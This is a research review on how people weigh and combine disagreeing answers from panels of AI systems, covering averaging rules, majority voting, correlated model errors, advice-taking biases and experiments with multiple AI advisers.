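South Seattle Emerald's *When Do We Have Enough Information to Make a Decision?* (2024) describes an experiment in which one group read only arguments for a proposal and another read only arguments against it. Both groups were highly confident in their recommendations and believed that most people would agree. When the researchers then gave each group the other side's arguments, both ended up nearly evenly split, much like a control group, and became less confident and less sure that others agreed. The researchers had predicted that people would mostly stick to their recommendations.

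The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence also notes that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence, so the manager's confidence may not rise with every AI output she reads. If the first three outputs agree, she may grow more certain with each, then lose much of that certainty when the fourth contradicts them. Lower confidence isn't necessarily better calibrated. If she falls from 80% to 50% on a question where she would be right 75% of the time, she goes from 5 points overconfident to 25 points underconfident. Researchers on advice have directly studied the separate problem of how people reach a final answer from opposed ones.

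### What the inverted U measured

Accuracy in these experiments mostly levelled off. In *Human Information Processing* (1967), Schroder, Driver and Streufert proposed an inverted U for the complexity of people's thinking, meaning how many aspects of a situation a person distinguishes and how far she connects them. They argued that this complexity peaks at a moderate level of demand from the environment, and that the peak comes at a higher level for some people than for others. Complexity is not a measure of accuracy, because a person can have an elaborate understanding of a situation and still be wrong about it.

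Later researchers plotted decision performance on the vertical axis. Rötzel cites such work from accounting, management information systems, organisation science and consumer research. The studies used to support the curve therefore measured different things, and some of their measures could show a decline when none had occurred.

In a well-known dispute, consumer researchers disagreed about whether too much information makes people choose worse. Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974) asked people to describe their ideal product and then choose among several brands. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the brand closest to that ideal, and treated both the number of brands and the number of facts about each brand as information. They reported that people chose worse when given too much information. Russo (1974) re-examined the data in *More Information Is Better*. A person who picks at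 random is right one time in four with four brands, but only one time in twelve with twelve, so scores can fall as brands are added even if people choose just as skilfully. Once Russo allowed for this, more information appeared to help.

Researchers who study AI panels could make the same mistake. Five outputs about whether an order will be late give a person more evidence, but the question still has two possible answers. Five outputs that each recommend a different supplier also give the person more answers to choose from, so a random guess is less likely to be right as the panel grows.

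Self-ratings cause a different problem because they can differ from the actual quality of a decision. *GenAI literacy and perceived decision quality in e-commerce* measures how people who shop with generative AI rate their own decisions, including their confidence in the final choice. By that measure, Slovic's handicappers would have made better decisions with 40 variables than with five, although they picked no more winners. A study could also report that overload harmed decision quality when people only felt worse about equally good decisions.

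Bankruptcy predictions can be checked against outcomes, because a company either fails or survives. In *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, Hwang and Lin (1999) pooled 31 bankruptcy prediction experiments and concluded that both more varied and more repetitive information made decisions worse. This is better evidence that extra information harms decisions than a survey of how people feel, though it covers only one kind of financial forecast. The finding on repetition is relevant to AI panels, where several systems may give the same reason in different words.

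*The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013), by Haran, Ritov and Mellers, links errors in prediction to searching for too little information. A manager who reads only one output, believing that more information would only make them overconfident, could do worse than one who reads three.

### Choice overload as a test of generality

If too much material harms judgment in general, it should also harm people choosing between products. *Mate Choice Plurality, Choice Overload, and Singlehood* describes the best-known evidence for this, a grocery store tasting table where 30% of customers who saw six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. Other researchers found similar effects with pens, chocolates and coffee.

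*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with a total of 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was close to zero, but results varied a great deal. More options did harm in some experiments and helped in others.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) tried to explain the variation in *Choice overload*, which drew on 99 observations from 7,202 participants. They identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

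- the decision is difficult, for instance because time is short;
- the options are hard to compare, as when none is clearly best;
- people don't know what they want;
- people have to make a choice, and aren't just browsing.

One meta-analysis found a significant overall effect after accounting for these conditions. The two meta-analyses are compatible because an effect that appears under some conditions and reverses under others can average out to zero.

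The experiments show that the number of options can matter under particular conditions, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes people wrong. They mostly measured whether shoppers bought something or how satisfied they were, and a choice of jam can't be correct or incorrect. A manager with five conflicting forecasts, no settled view and a decision due today would meet most of the four conditions, but the findings may not apply to the accuracy of her judgment.

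Newer work uses similar measures. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose among four or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied, and appeared more likely to do one, than people who were offered only one. This shows that having some choice helps, but not whether 16 options are too many. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, which used recordings of brain activity and gaze, reports that making the choice less demanding did not relieve the overload.

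That study starts from a model in which people examine more options only while the expected benefit justifies the effort. The model implies that accuracy levels off as the number of outputs grows. Someone who stops reading after the fourth of nine outputs is neither helped nor confused by the other five, though she misses the good ones if they came last.

### Where accuracy has fallen

The clearest declines in accuracy come from the four experiments in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), in which Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw statistics such as the half-time score, and half of the participants also saw the team names. The names made fans more confident but made participants less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics and sometimes backed a familiar team against the odds. When fans bet real money, those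 who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

The Brunswik Society (2022), a group concerned with how people judge from cues, reports that words had a similar effect in research on how well people judge rapport between others. Judges saw, heard or read parts of a 50-second interaction. They judged rapport best from silent video and did worse the more of the conversation they could follow. Judges from the eight cultures analysed so far performed almost identically.

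In both cases, people did worse because the new material drew them away from better cues, not because they had too much to handle. Two team names add little to a table of statistics, and most people can follow 50 seconds of talk. Training that enlarged their memory would probably not have helped, but telling them to ignore the team names might have.

The two experiments that came closest to testing quantity alone gave people up to 30 statistics per team and up to 40 variables per horse, and average accuracy did not fall in either. Studies of several kinds of expert therefore support the view that accuracy levels off while confidence rises. The evidence that quantity itself lowers accuracy comes mainly from the bankruptcy studies and from a few individuals, such as the three handicappers who got worse.

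An AI output could have the same effect as a team name. If the ninth answer in a panel is fluent, familiar in tone and wrong, the manager may give less weight to the supplier's record and judge less accurately with nine outputs than with eight. To show that the number of outputs caused the drop, researchers would have to vary the size of the panel while keeping the quality of its outputs the same.

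## How people combine answers that disagree

After reading all five forecasts, the manager needs one number to decide about a backup supplier. The average of the forecasts is 0.54, and the median, the middle value when they are in order, is 0.65. Both are sensible ways to combine them, but if she would pay for the backup at any probability below 0.60, she would pay if she used the average and not if she used the median.

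### Averages, medians and odds

Averaging comes with a guarantee. For forecasts *p*ᵢ with average *p̄* and an outcome *y* of 0 or 1,

(*p̄* − *y*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

The Brier score of the average forecast equals the average Brier score of the individual forecasts minus their spread. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) takes this identity from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). If the order arrives on time, the five systems score 0.263 on average and the spread is 0.051, so their average forecast of 0.54 scores 0.212. If the order is late, the systems average 0.343 and the average forecast scores 0.292. In both cases, the average forecast scores better than the systems do on average. It doesn't beat every system, but the manager can't know in advance which ones will do better.

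Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, explain why averaging helps with estimates of quantities. Suppose one system predicts that delivery will take 12 days, another predicts 20, and it takes 15. The systems are off by four days on average, but the average of their predictions, 16, is off by only one. Larrick and Soll call this *bracketing*, because the two estimates fall on either side of the truth and their errors partly cancel. If delivery had taken 22 days, both predictions would have been too low, and the systems' average error and the error of the average prediction would both have been six days. The average prediction is therefore never further off than the systems' average error, and it is closer whenever the estimates bracket the truth. Larrick and Soll argue that people misappreciate this principle. In the first example, it is easy to assume that the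 average prediction must be off by four days.

The median protects against a single bad answer. Suppose the system that answered 0.20 had misread the question and given the probability of a late delivery. Correcting its answer to 0.80 would raise the average from 0.54 to 0.66 but the median only from 0.65 to 0.70. This resistance to single answers is a drawback if that system is the only one that has information about the strike vote, because the median would be the same even if the system had answered 0.01. Medians have worked well for AI forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the median of forecasts from twelve language models was about as accurate as a human crowd.

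Neither rule is ideal if each system has evidence that the others lack. Suppose half of all such orders arrive on time, and each system started from that figure and adjusted it for its own unrelated evidence. The manager should then convert the forecasts to odds and multiply them. A forecast of 0.80 is 4 to 1 and a forecast of 0.20 is 1 to 4, so they cancel, as do 0.65 and 0.35. The combined forecast is therefore the remaining one, 0.70.

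The combined forecast also depends on whether the systems used the same evidence. If two systems both answered 0.80 from unrelated evidence, multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or 0.94. If they both relied on the same evidence, the second answer adds nothing and the forecast should stay at 0.80.

### Counting votes

For a yes-or-no question, the manager can go with the majority. Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. With three advisers, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. For an odd number *k* of advisers who are each right with probability *p*, the general formula is

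Pr(majority correct) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every *j* greater than *k*/2

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* advisers from *k*. It gives 83.7% for five advisers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces the idea to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as such a group grows.

Condorcet's result requires each adviser to be right more than half the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time, and adding more advisers would lower that figure further. The result also requires the advisers' answers to be independent, and those of AI systems mostly aren't.

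### When to follow one adviser

Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people who see someone else's estimate tend either to average it with their own or to choose one of the two. They compared these strategies using a model based on the probability that a person identifies the better judge, the difference in the two judges' accuracy, and the redundancy between the judges. Averaging was usually more effective, which they describe as surprising. People who choose therefore often give up accuracy.

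Choosing one prediction can beat averaging if a person picks the better source often enough. Suppose a manager uses two systems to predict delivery times, and neither tends to be early or late. One has errors with a standard deviation of one day and the other of two days, so their mean squared errors are 1 and 4. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their predictions has a mean squared error of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. Always following the better system would reduce this to 1. But if the manager identifies the better system only three times in four, her expected mean squared error is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75, which is worse than averaging. She would have to pick correctly about 92% of the time to match the average.

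Choosing one system becomes more attractive when the systems make similar errors. If the errors in this example correlate at 0.5, the average's mean squared error rises to 1.75, and a person can match that by picking the better system 75% of the time. If the two systems were equally accurate, choosing one could never beat averaging them.

Some panels of AI systems contain one member that is more accurate than the majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. In one of Kohli's tests, the best of nine models scored 84.2% and the majority 77.7%. But Kohli points out that finding the best model requires knowing the right answers. A manager with several hundred past forecasts from each system might be able to identify the best one, but a manager who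 signed up for all five last week could not.

### Giving one's own view too much weight

People are more willing to average when none of the answers is theirs. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) had participants either combine other people's estimates or revise their own after seeing someone else's. Participants averaged other people's estimates but often ignored the other person's estimate when revising their own, although feedback about the accuracy of past judgments was identical in both tasks. Soll and Mannes found two explanations inadequate: that people know the reasons only for their own answer, and that they think they are better judges.

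Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, had people make an estimate, showed them two, four or eight other opinions, and asked for a final estimate. Participants gave little weight to opinions far from their own, and seeing more opinions didn't remove this bias. The advice still improved their accuracy substantially, though less than it could have.

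Suppose the manager guessed 0.75 before she opened the panel. If she dismisses the forecasts of 0.35 and 0.20 as too far from her own and averages the other three with her guess, she gets about 0.73. If she had averaged her guess with all five, she would have gotten about 0.58 and paid for the backup supplier.

Disagreement among advisers can strengthen this tendency. The experiment in *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* varied how far other people's judgments were from each other and from the participant's. These judgments had less influence when they were more spread out. A single person who confirmed the participant's judgment also markedly reduced the influence of those who were further away. A panel that disagrees will often contain an answer close to the user's own. Two of the manager's five forecasts are within 0.05 of her guess, which may be enough for her to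 disregard the strike vote. But participants' strategies differed a great deal, so this won't describe every manager.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, theorise that people would use other opinions better if they suspended their own judgment. The manager could try this by reading the panel's answers before she forms a view. Participants in the judge-advisor procedure can't, because they must answer before they see any advice. Experiments that use this procedure may therefore exaggerate how much people discount AI answers on subjects they have no opinion about.

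### Choosing advisers who agree

The manager also decides which systems to consult. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, studied this kind of choice in nine experiments and analysed data from 360 people. Participants answered questions first with one computer-generated adviser and then with another. Afterwards they could choose which of the two would advise them on each question.

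In the dots task, participants saw two boxes for 0.3 seconds and judged which one contained more dots. In the dates task, they judged when historical events happened, and some learned the right answer after each question during the introductory rounds. The table shows how often participants chose the adviser named first in each row.

| Pair of advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
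|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| Agrees more often or less often | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54%* | 49%* | 83% |

\* Not significantly different from 50%.

Without feedback, participants in both tasks preferred the adviser who agreed with them more often. Agreement can be a reasonable, if indirect, sign of accuracy, because a more accurate adviser will usually agree more often with anyone who does better than chance. In the dots task, participants were right 71% of the time before advice. If an adviser's accuracy is independent of the participant's, an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees in 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20 = 63% of cases, while one who is right 60% of the time agrees in 54%.

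Agreement is a weak sign of accuracy, however. A 20-point difference in accuracy between advisers produces a difference of only eight points in agreement. In the dates task, where participants' own first answers were right 59% of the time, the gap in agreement shrank to about four points, and participants had only 15 questions with each adviser to notice it. This may be why they didn't prefer the more accurate adviser until they received feedback.

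Agreement can also mislead when the adviser shares the person's biases or adapts its advice to her opinion. Jaquiery and Yeung built advisers that adapted their advice in this way. In the dots task, participants' accuracy rose by five points with help from the accurate adviser and fell by one point with help from the agreeing one. Yet when participants chose between the two without feedback, they had no overall preference. Some always chose the accurate adviser, some always chose the agreeing one, and the rest chose each some of the time. With feedback on the dates task, participants chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

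The manager eventually finds out whether each order arrived, so she could record how often each system was right. She will rarely get such clear feedback if she asks the same systems to summarise a contract or suggest a strategy, and she may then start to favour the ones that tend to agree with her.

### How much a panel of similar systems is worth

The vote calculation assumed that advisers err independently. When their errors are correlated, adding advisers brings less new information, and the *effective number of outputs* measures how much less. Suppose the errors of *k* outputs each have variance *s*², and any two of them correlate at *r*. The variance of the average error adds up *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rs*², and divides the total by *k*²:

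[*ks*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rs*²]/*k*² = *s*²[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*

The average of *m* independent outputs would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With an error correlation of 0.5, five outputs are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent ones, and nine are equivalent to 1.8. As the number of outputs *k* grows, the equivalent number of independent outputs *m* approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the error correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, therefore, no number of outputs is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

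| Error correlation | 3 outputs | 5 outputs | 9 outputs | Most any panel can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The loss can be large in practice, and it also affects models other than language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines 28 models that forecast the spread of COVID-19 in the United States. Combining them should have improved accuracy by 97% if they had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, but the actual improvement was 34%.

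The formula assumes that all outputs are equally accurate and all pairs are equally correlated. It also covers only errors that vary from case to case. If all five systems are 0.10 too optimistic about every supplier, their average will also be 0.10 too optimistic, and adding more systems with the same bias won't reduce the error.

The effective number also doesn't show how often a majority vote will be right. Suppose five advisers all give the same answer half the time and answer independently the other half, and each is right 70% of the time in both cases. Their errors correlate at 0.5. The majority is right 70% of the time when they share an answer and 83.7% of the time when they answer independently, which averages to 77%. Another panel with the same correlation could do better or worse, depending on which advisers fail together.

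### Evidence that language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

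These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. They are not values of *r* in the formula, which measures whether the models tend to fail on the same questions. Several newer studies estimate *r* directly.

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one statement follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two AI responses was better. They tested a panel of five small models that anyone can download, each given two prompts, and several panels of leading commercial models.

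| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 |

Differences in question difficulty seem to explain little of why models fail together, even though they would make unrelated models do so too. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points below what Kohli predicted for independent models, and differences in difficulty accounted for at most about a seventh of that gap. Kohli also estimated that ten people's answers to the same kinds of question would be worth between four and six independent ones.

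Better models appear to share more of their mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the fact that accurate models often agree because both are right. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

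Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models from different companies also had highly correlated errors. Each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different developers. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

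Mixing models of different ability did more to increase independence. The average correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. Even so, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, because the extra independence didn't make up for the weaker members' much lower accuracy. On a second set of questions, where the leading models lost most of their advantage, the mixed panel was right more often, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

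Forecasts are closer to the manager's problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This figure probably overstates how redundant the models are, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecast is far too low, so errors correlate even among forecasters who share no mistake. But Spiro also found that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't correct that.

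Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions, using up to three forecasts from any one model. The best combination used four models. Removing Grok 4, only the third most accurate on its own, lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. These differences are small, and the researchers chose and scored the combination on the same questions, so it might not be the best on new ones.

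### Mistaking repetition for agreement

Agreement between models is still informative. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the majority when they disagreed. A manager is therefore right to be less confident when her models disagree, but unanimity does not make an answer nearly certain. Kohli's models were wrong in 9% of unanimous cases, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02%.

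Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, theorise that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict, yet gain some confidence from a false consensus among opinions that are not independent. People could then be more confident in their less accurate judgments. Undervaluing conflicting opinions would also lead them to distrust some of the panels most worth averaging, because among equally accurate forecasts, those that are further apart have a more accurate average.

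In the four studies in Mannes (2009), *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, people rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones, and distinguished between them more sharply when group size was salient. Trusting larger groups more is sensible when the judges are independent. But a display showing that nine out of nine AI systems agreed would draw attention to the number nine, even though the panel might be worth only about two independent opinions.

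Shared sources also matter when systems disagree. Suppose the three systems that gave the manager 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65 all relied on the same record of punctual deliveries, while the other two used separate information. If she counts the three as one source with an average of 0.72, and averages that with 0.35 and 0.20, she gets 0.42, compared with 0.54 if she counts all five separately. Asking each system where it got its information would reveal the overlap.

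Comparing answers from different models wouldn't reveal every shared error. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between different models can be a good guide to correct reasoning, but also examines cases where four models agreed on a wrong answer. In one chemistry problem, all four correctly calculated the energy of a reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the expected answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. They had all followed the usual convention of reporting such energies per mole, rather than copying a faulty source.

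## Experiments with several AI advisers

A formula can combine the manager's five forecasts, but she may prefer to read them and decide for herself. In a few recent experiments, researchers tested how well people do this by showing participants two or more AI answers to the same question and checking their decisions against the truth.

### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and 260 of them took part in the study of how the number of AI advisers affects judgment. Each person judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dating participant would want to meet a partner again. Participants had one, three or five advisers throughout, with 26 to 32 people for each combination of question and number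 of advisers.

The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a yes or no through a series of questions about the facts. Tsuchiya and Baba trained them on 500 past cases and kept only those that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right. GPT-4o, a language model, then turned the three facts that mattered most to each prediction into a short explanation. Because every adviser was 70% accurate, enlarging the panel added advice without changing the advisers' average accuracy.

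Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. On the income task, average accuracy after advice was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy after advice was 64% with one and 68% with three. Both differences were statistically significant. The number of advisers had no significant effect on predictions of reoffending, and participants with five advisers did not score significantly higher than those with one on any task.

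This is only weak evidence that a fourth and fifth adviser add nothing. The gain on income from one adviser to three has a p-value of 0.012, which implies a standard error of a little over one point, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of two points between three and five advisers. On dating, people with five advisers scored higher than people with one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

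Participants also gained less from the advice than they could have. Anyone who copied a single adviser on every case would have been right 70% of the time. Participants with one adviser barely beat that on the income task, and the median participant fell short of it on the dating task even with three advisers. The majority answer of three advisers with independent errors would have been right 78% of the time, but these advisers were trained on the same 500 cases and probably made some of the same mistakes.

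Judging a panel of five was less demanding here than it would be for the manager. Participants got 15 reasons, three from each adviser, which is the same number she has to read. But all 15 came from the seven to eleven facts that participants had already seen, so no adviser could bring up a new fact, such as a strike vote that the others had missed. The advisers could only suggest how much each fact should count, so participants mostly had to decide how far to trust the advisers' votes.

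### What a dissenting adviser changes

The groups with five advisers saw panels that were unanimous, had one dissenter, or split three to two. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer contradicted the majority. It shows how often participants switched when the majority was right, and how often they kept their own answer when the majority was wrong.

| Task | Participant's response | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
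|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Switched to correct advice | 99% | 80% | 31% |
| Income | Kept a correct answer | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Reoffending | Switched to correct advice | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Reoffending | Kept a correct answer | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| Dating | Switched to correct advice | 63% | 43% | 24% |
| Dating | Kept a correct answer | 44% | 62% | 67% |

Unanimous panels had the most influence on the income questions. Participants who were wrong almost always switched, but those who were right also gave up their answer 80% of the time. When one adviser dissented, participants who were right gave up their answer only about half the time.

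Tsuchiya and Baba recommend that designers highlight minority views, because a single dissenter reduces the pressure to conform. Their results suggest that a dissenter can also make people less likely to accept correct advice. On the reoffending task, one dissenter nearly halved the rate of switching to correct advice and did not help people keep correct answers. The trade-off was clearer in the groups with three advisers. When one of the three dissented, participants kept a correct answer 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 21% to 42% when the panel was unanimous. But they switched to correct advice only 31% to 46% of the time, compared with 54% to 90% when the panel was unanimous.

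Participants' accuracy still improved on all three tasks after they read advice from panels that split two to one or four to one. It didn't improve significantly on any task when the panel split three to two. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after a three-to-two split. On the income task, for example, a three-to-two split lowered it from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Some participants may have switched because they felt pressure to go along with the group, and others because they counted votes. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct," and another mentioned thinking "in terms of majority voting." Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that both played a part. They tested whether people who felt more pressure, or who rated the AI as more intelligent, switched more often. Three of the 18 correlations were significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

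In their second study, they tested for social pressure in another way, by giving a further 88 people advice from three advisers with human names, photographs and a conversational tone. One participant found an adviser called William "a bit pushy," but on average the group was no more accurate and no more likely to switch than people with plain advisers. If a wish to fit in had driven most of the switching, names and faces would probably have increased it.

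### Overload or weak evidence?

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the result for three-two splits to confusion from information overload. But a three-two split also carries little information. Suppose that advisers err independently, each is right with probability *p*, and the two answers are equally likely before anyone gives advice. If the majority leads by *d* votes, the odds that it is right are

[*p*/(1 − *p*)]ᵈ

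When each adviser is right 70% of the time, a majority that leads by five votes is right 99% of the time, and one that leads by three is right 93% of the time. A majority that leads by one vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. A participant who reads five explanations and finds a three-two split has therefore learned no more about the answer than someone who read one explanation.

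This can't be the whole story, because a two-one split is also a lead of one vote, and participants did improve after reading those. If the majorities were equally accurate, the extra reading might be what made the difference. The accuracy of the majority can be estimated from how participants responded. If the majority is right in a share *q* of its disagreements with participants, and the participants are right in the rest, then

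final accuracy = *q* × (rate of switching to correct advice) + (1 − *q*) × (rate of keeping a correct answer)

For three-two splits on the dating task, participants ended up right in 38% of disagreements. They switched to correct advice 24% of the time and kept a correct answer 67% of the time. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the advice was correct, then 0.38 = 0.24*q* + 0.67(1 − *q*), and *q* is about 0.67. The table gives *q* for each task, estimated the same way.

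| Estimated accuracy of the majority when it contradicted the participant | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-one split | 64% | 64% | 61% |
| Three-two split | 32% | 63% | 67% |

These estimates are rough because they combine averages over people who saw different numbers of such cases. They could easily be off by ten points or more, and the figure for two-one splits on income is especially uncertain. Still, they suggest that the explanation differs by task. On income, three-two majorities that contradicted a participant were wrong about two-thirds of the time, so following them more often would have made people less accurate. Poor advice is enough to explain the lack of improvement on that task, without assuming overload.

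On reoffending and dating, three-two majorities seem to have been about as accurate as two-one majorities. Yet participants switched to a correct majority less often when it was three-two than when it was two-one (22% of cases compared with 31% on reoffending, and 24% compared with 37% on dating). Both differences are smaller than two standard errors. If they are real, overload could have caused them, or a simple rule such as changing one's answer only when a clear majority disagrees. People with five advisers may also have been more tired, because they read 250 explanations in one session without a break and answered a question about each, while people with three read 150.

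Participants' own ratings don't point to overload either. At the end of the session, they rated from 0 to 6 how much the AI had confused them.

| Average rating of confusion | 1 adviser | 3 advisers | 5 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.43 |
| Reoffending | 1.82 | 2.21 | 2.11 |
| Dating | 2.12 | 2.57 | 2.09 |

None of the differences between panel sizes was significant. But participants gave one rating for all 50 cases, so the three-two splits could have badly confused them without it showing in the average.

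Overload should also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. One measure of this is how often participants switched to right advice minus how often they switched to wrong advice. On income, the difference was 8 points with one adviser, 3 with three and 20 with five (with five, participants switched 69% of the time when the majority was right and 49% when it was wrong). The corresponding differences were 9, 11 and 15 points on reoffending, and −2, 6 and 1 on dating. These numbers are too noisy to show that larger panels help people tell good advice from bad, but between three advisers and five the difference fell only on dating, and only slightly.

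### Trusting advice more or less, without knowing when

Most of these differences are small. When faced with a three-two split on income, participants switched 31% of the time if the majority was right and 32% if it was wrong. Someone who can't judge the advice can still gain from it if it is right more often than they are. This could explain much of the improvement with three advisers.

Earlier experiments on second opinions produced a similar result. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people whether film reviews of nearly 300 words were positive or negative. All participants saw an AI system's answer, and some also saw a second opinion. In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion came from another person. In the next, with 516 people, the researchers attributed it to either another person or another AI model. The stated source made little difference.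 In both experiments, people who always saw a second opinion followed wrong AI answers less often but rejected right ones more often, especially when the second opinion frequently disagreed with the AI. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

The two effects can easily cancel out. Suppose an AI system is right on 80 of 100 reviews, and a person would accept all its answers without a second opinion. If second opinions lead her to reject a fifth of the 20 wrong answers, she gains four correct decisions. If they also lead her to reject a twentieth of the 80 right answers, she loses four. The more accurate the AI is, the higher her rejection rate for wrong answers must be, relative to her rate for right ones, for second opinions to help.

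Lu and colleagues found that second opinions often contradicted correct AI answers, so they ran a third experiment, with 336 people, in which some participants could choose when to see a second opinion. Those who asked for at least one followed wrong AI answers less often than comparable people who saw no second opinions, and they did not reject correct answers more often. This happened only when second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. Because participants chose whether to ask, those who did may already have been more careful judges.

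In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement within a single AI system. They had GPT-5.1 judge whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high, once from the photographs, once from the written specifications and once from both. Each of the 240 participants then judged 16 listings. All of them saw the overall verdict, which was based on both sources, and half also saw the two partial verdicts, each based on one source. Three car experts had decided the correct answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the partial verdicts agreed and when they conflicted.

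| | Partial verdicts hidden | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing: followed a correct overall verdict | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreeing: rejected a wrong overall verdict | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting: followed a correct overall verdict | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Conflicting: rejected a wrong overall verdict | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When participants saw the partial verdicts agree, they trusted both right and wrong verdicts more. When they saw the verdicts conflict, they behaved almost exactly as they did when the conflict was hidden. Mishra and colleagues had instead predicted that visible conflict would make people more critical of the overall verdict.

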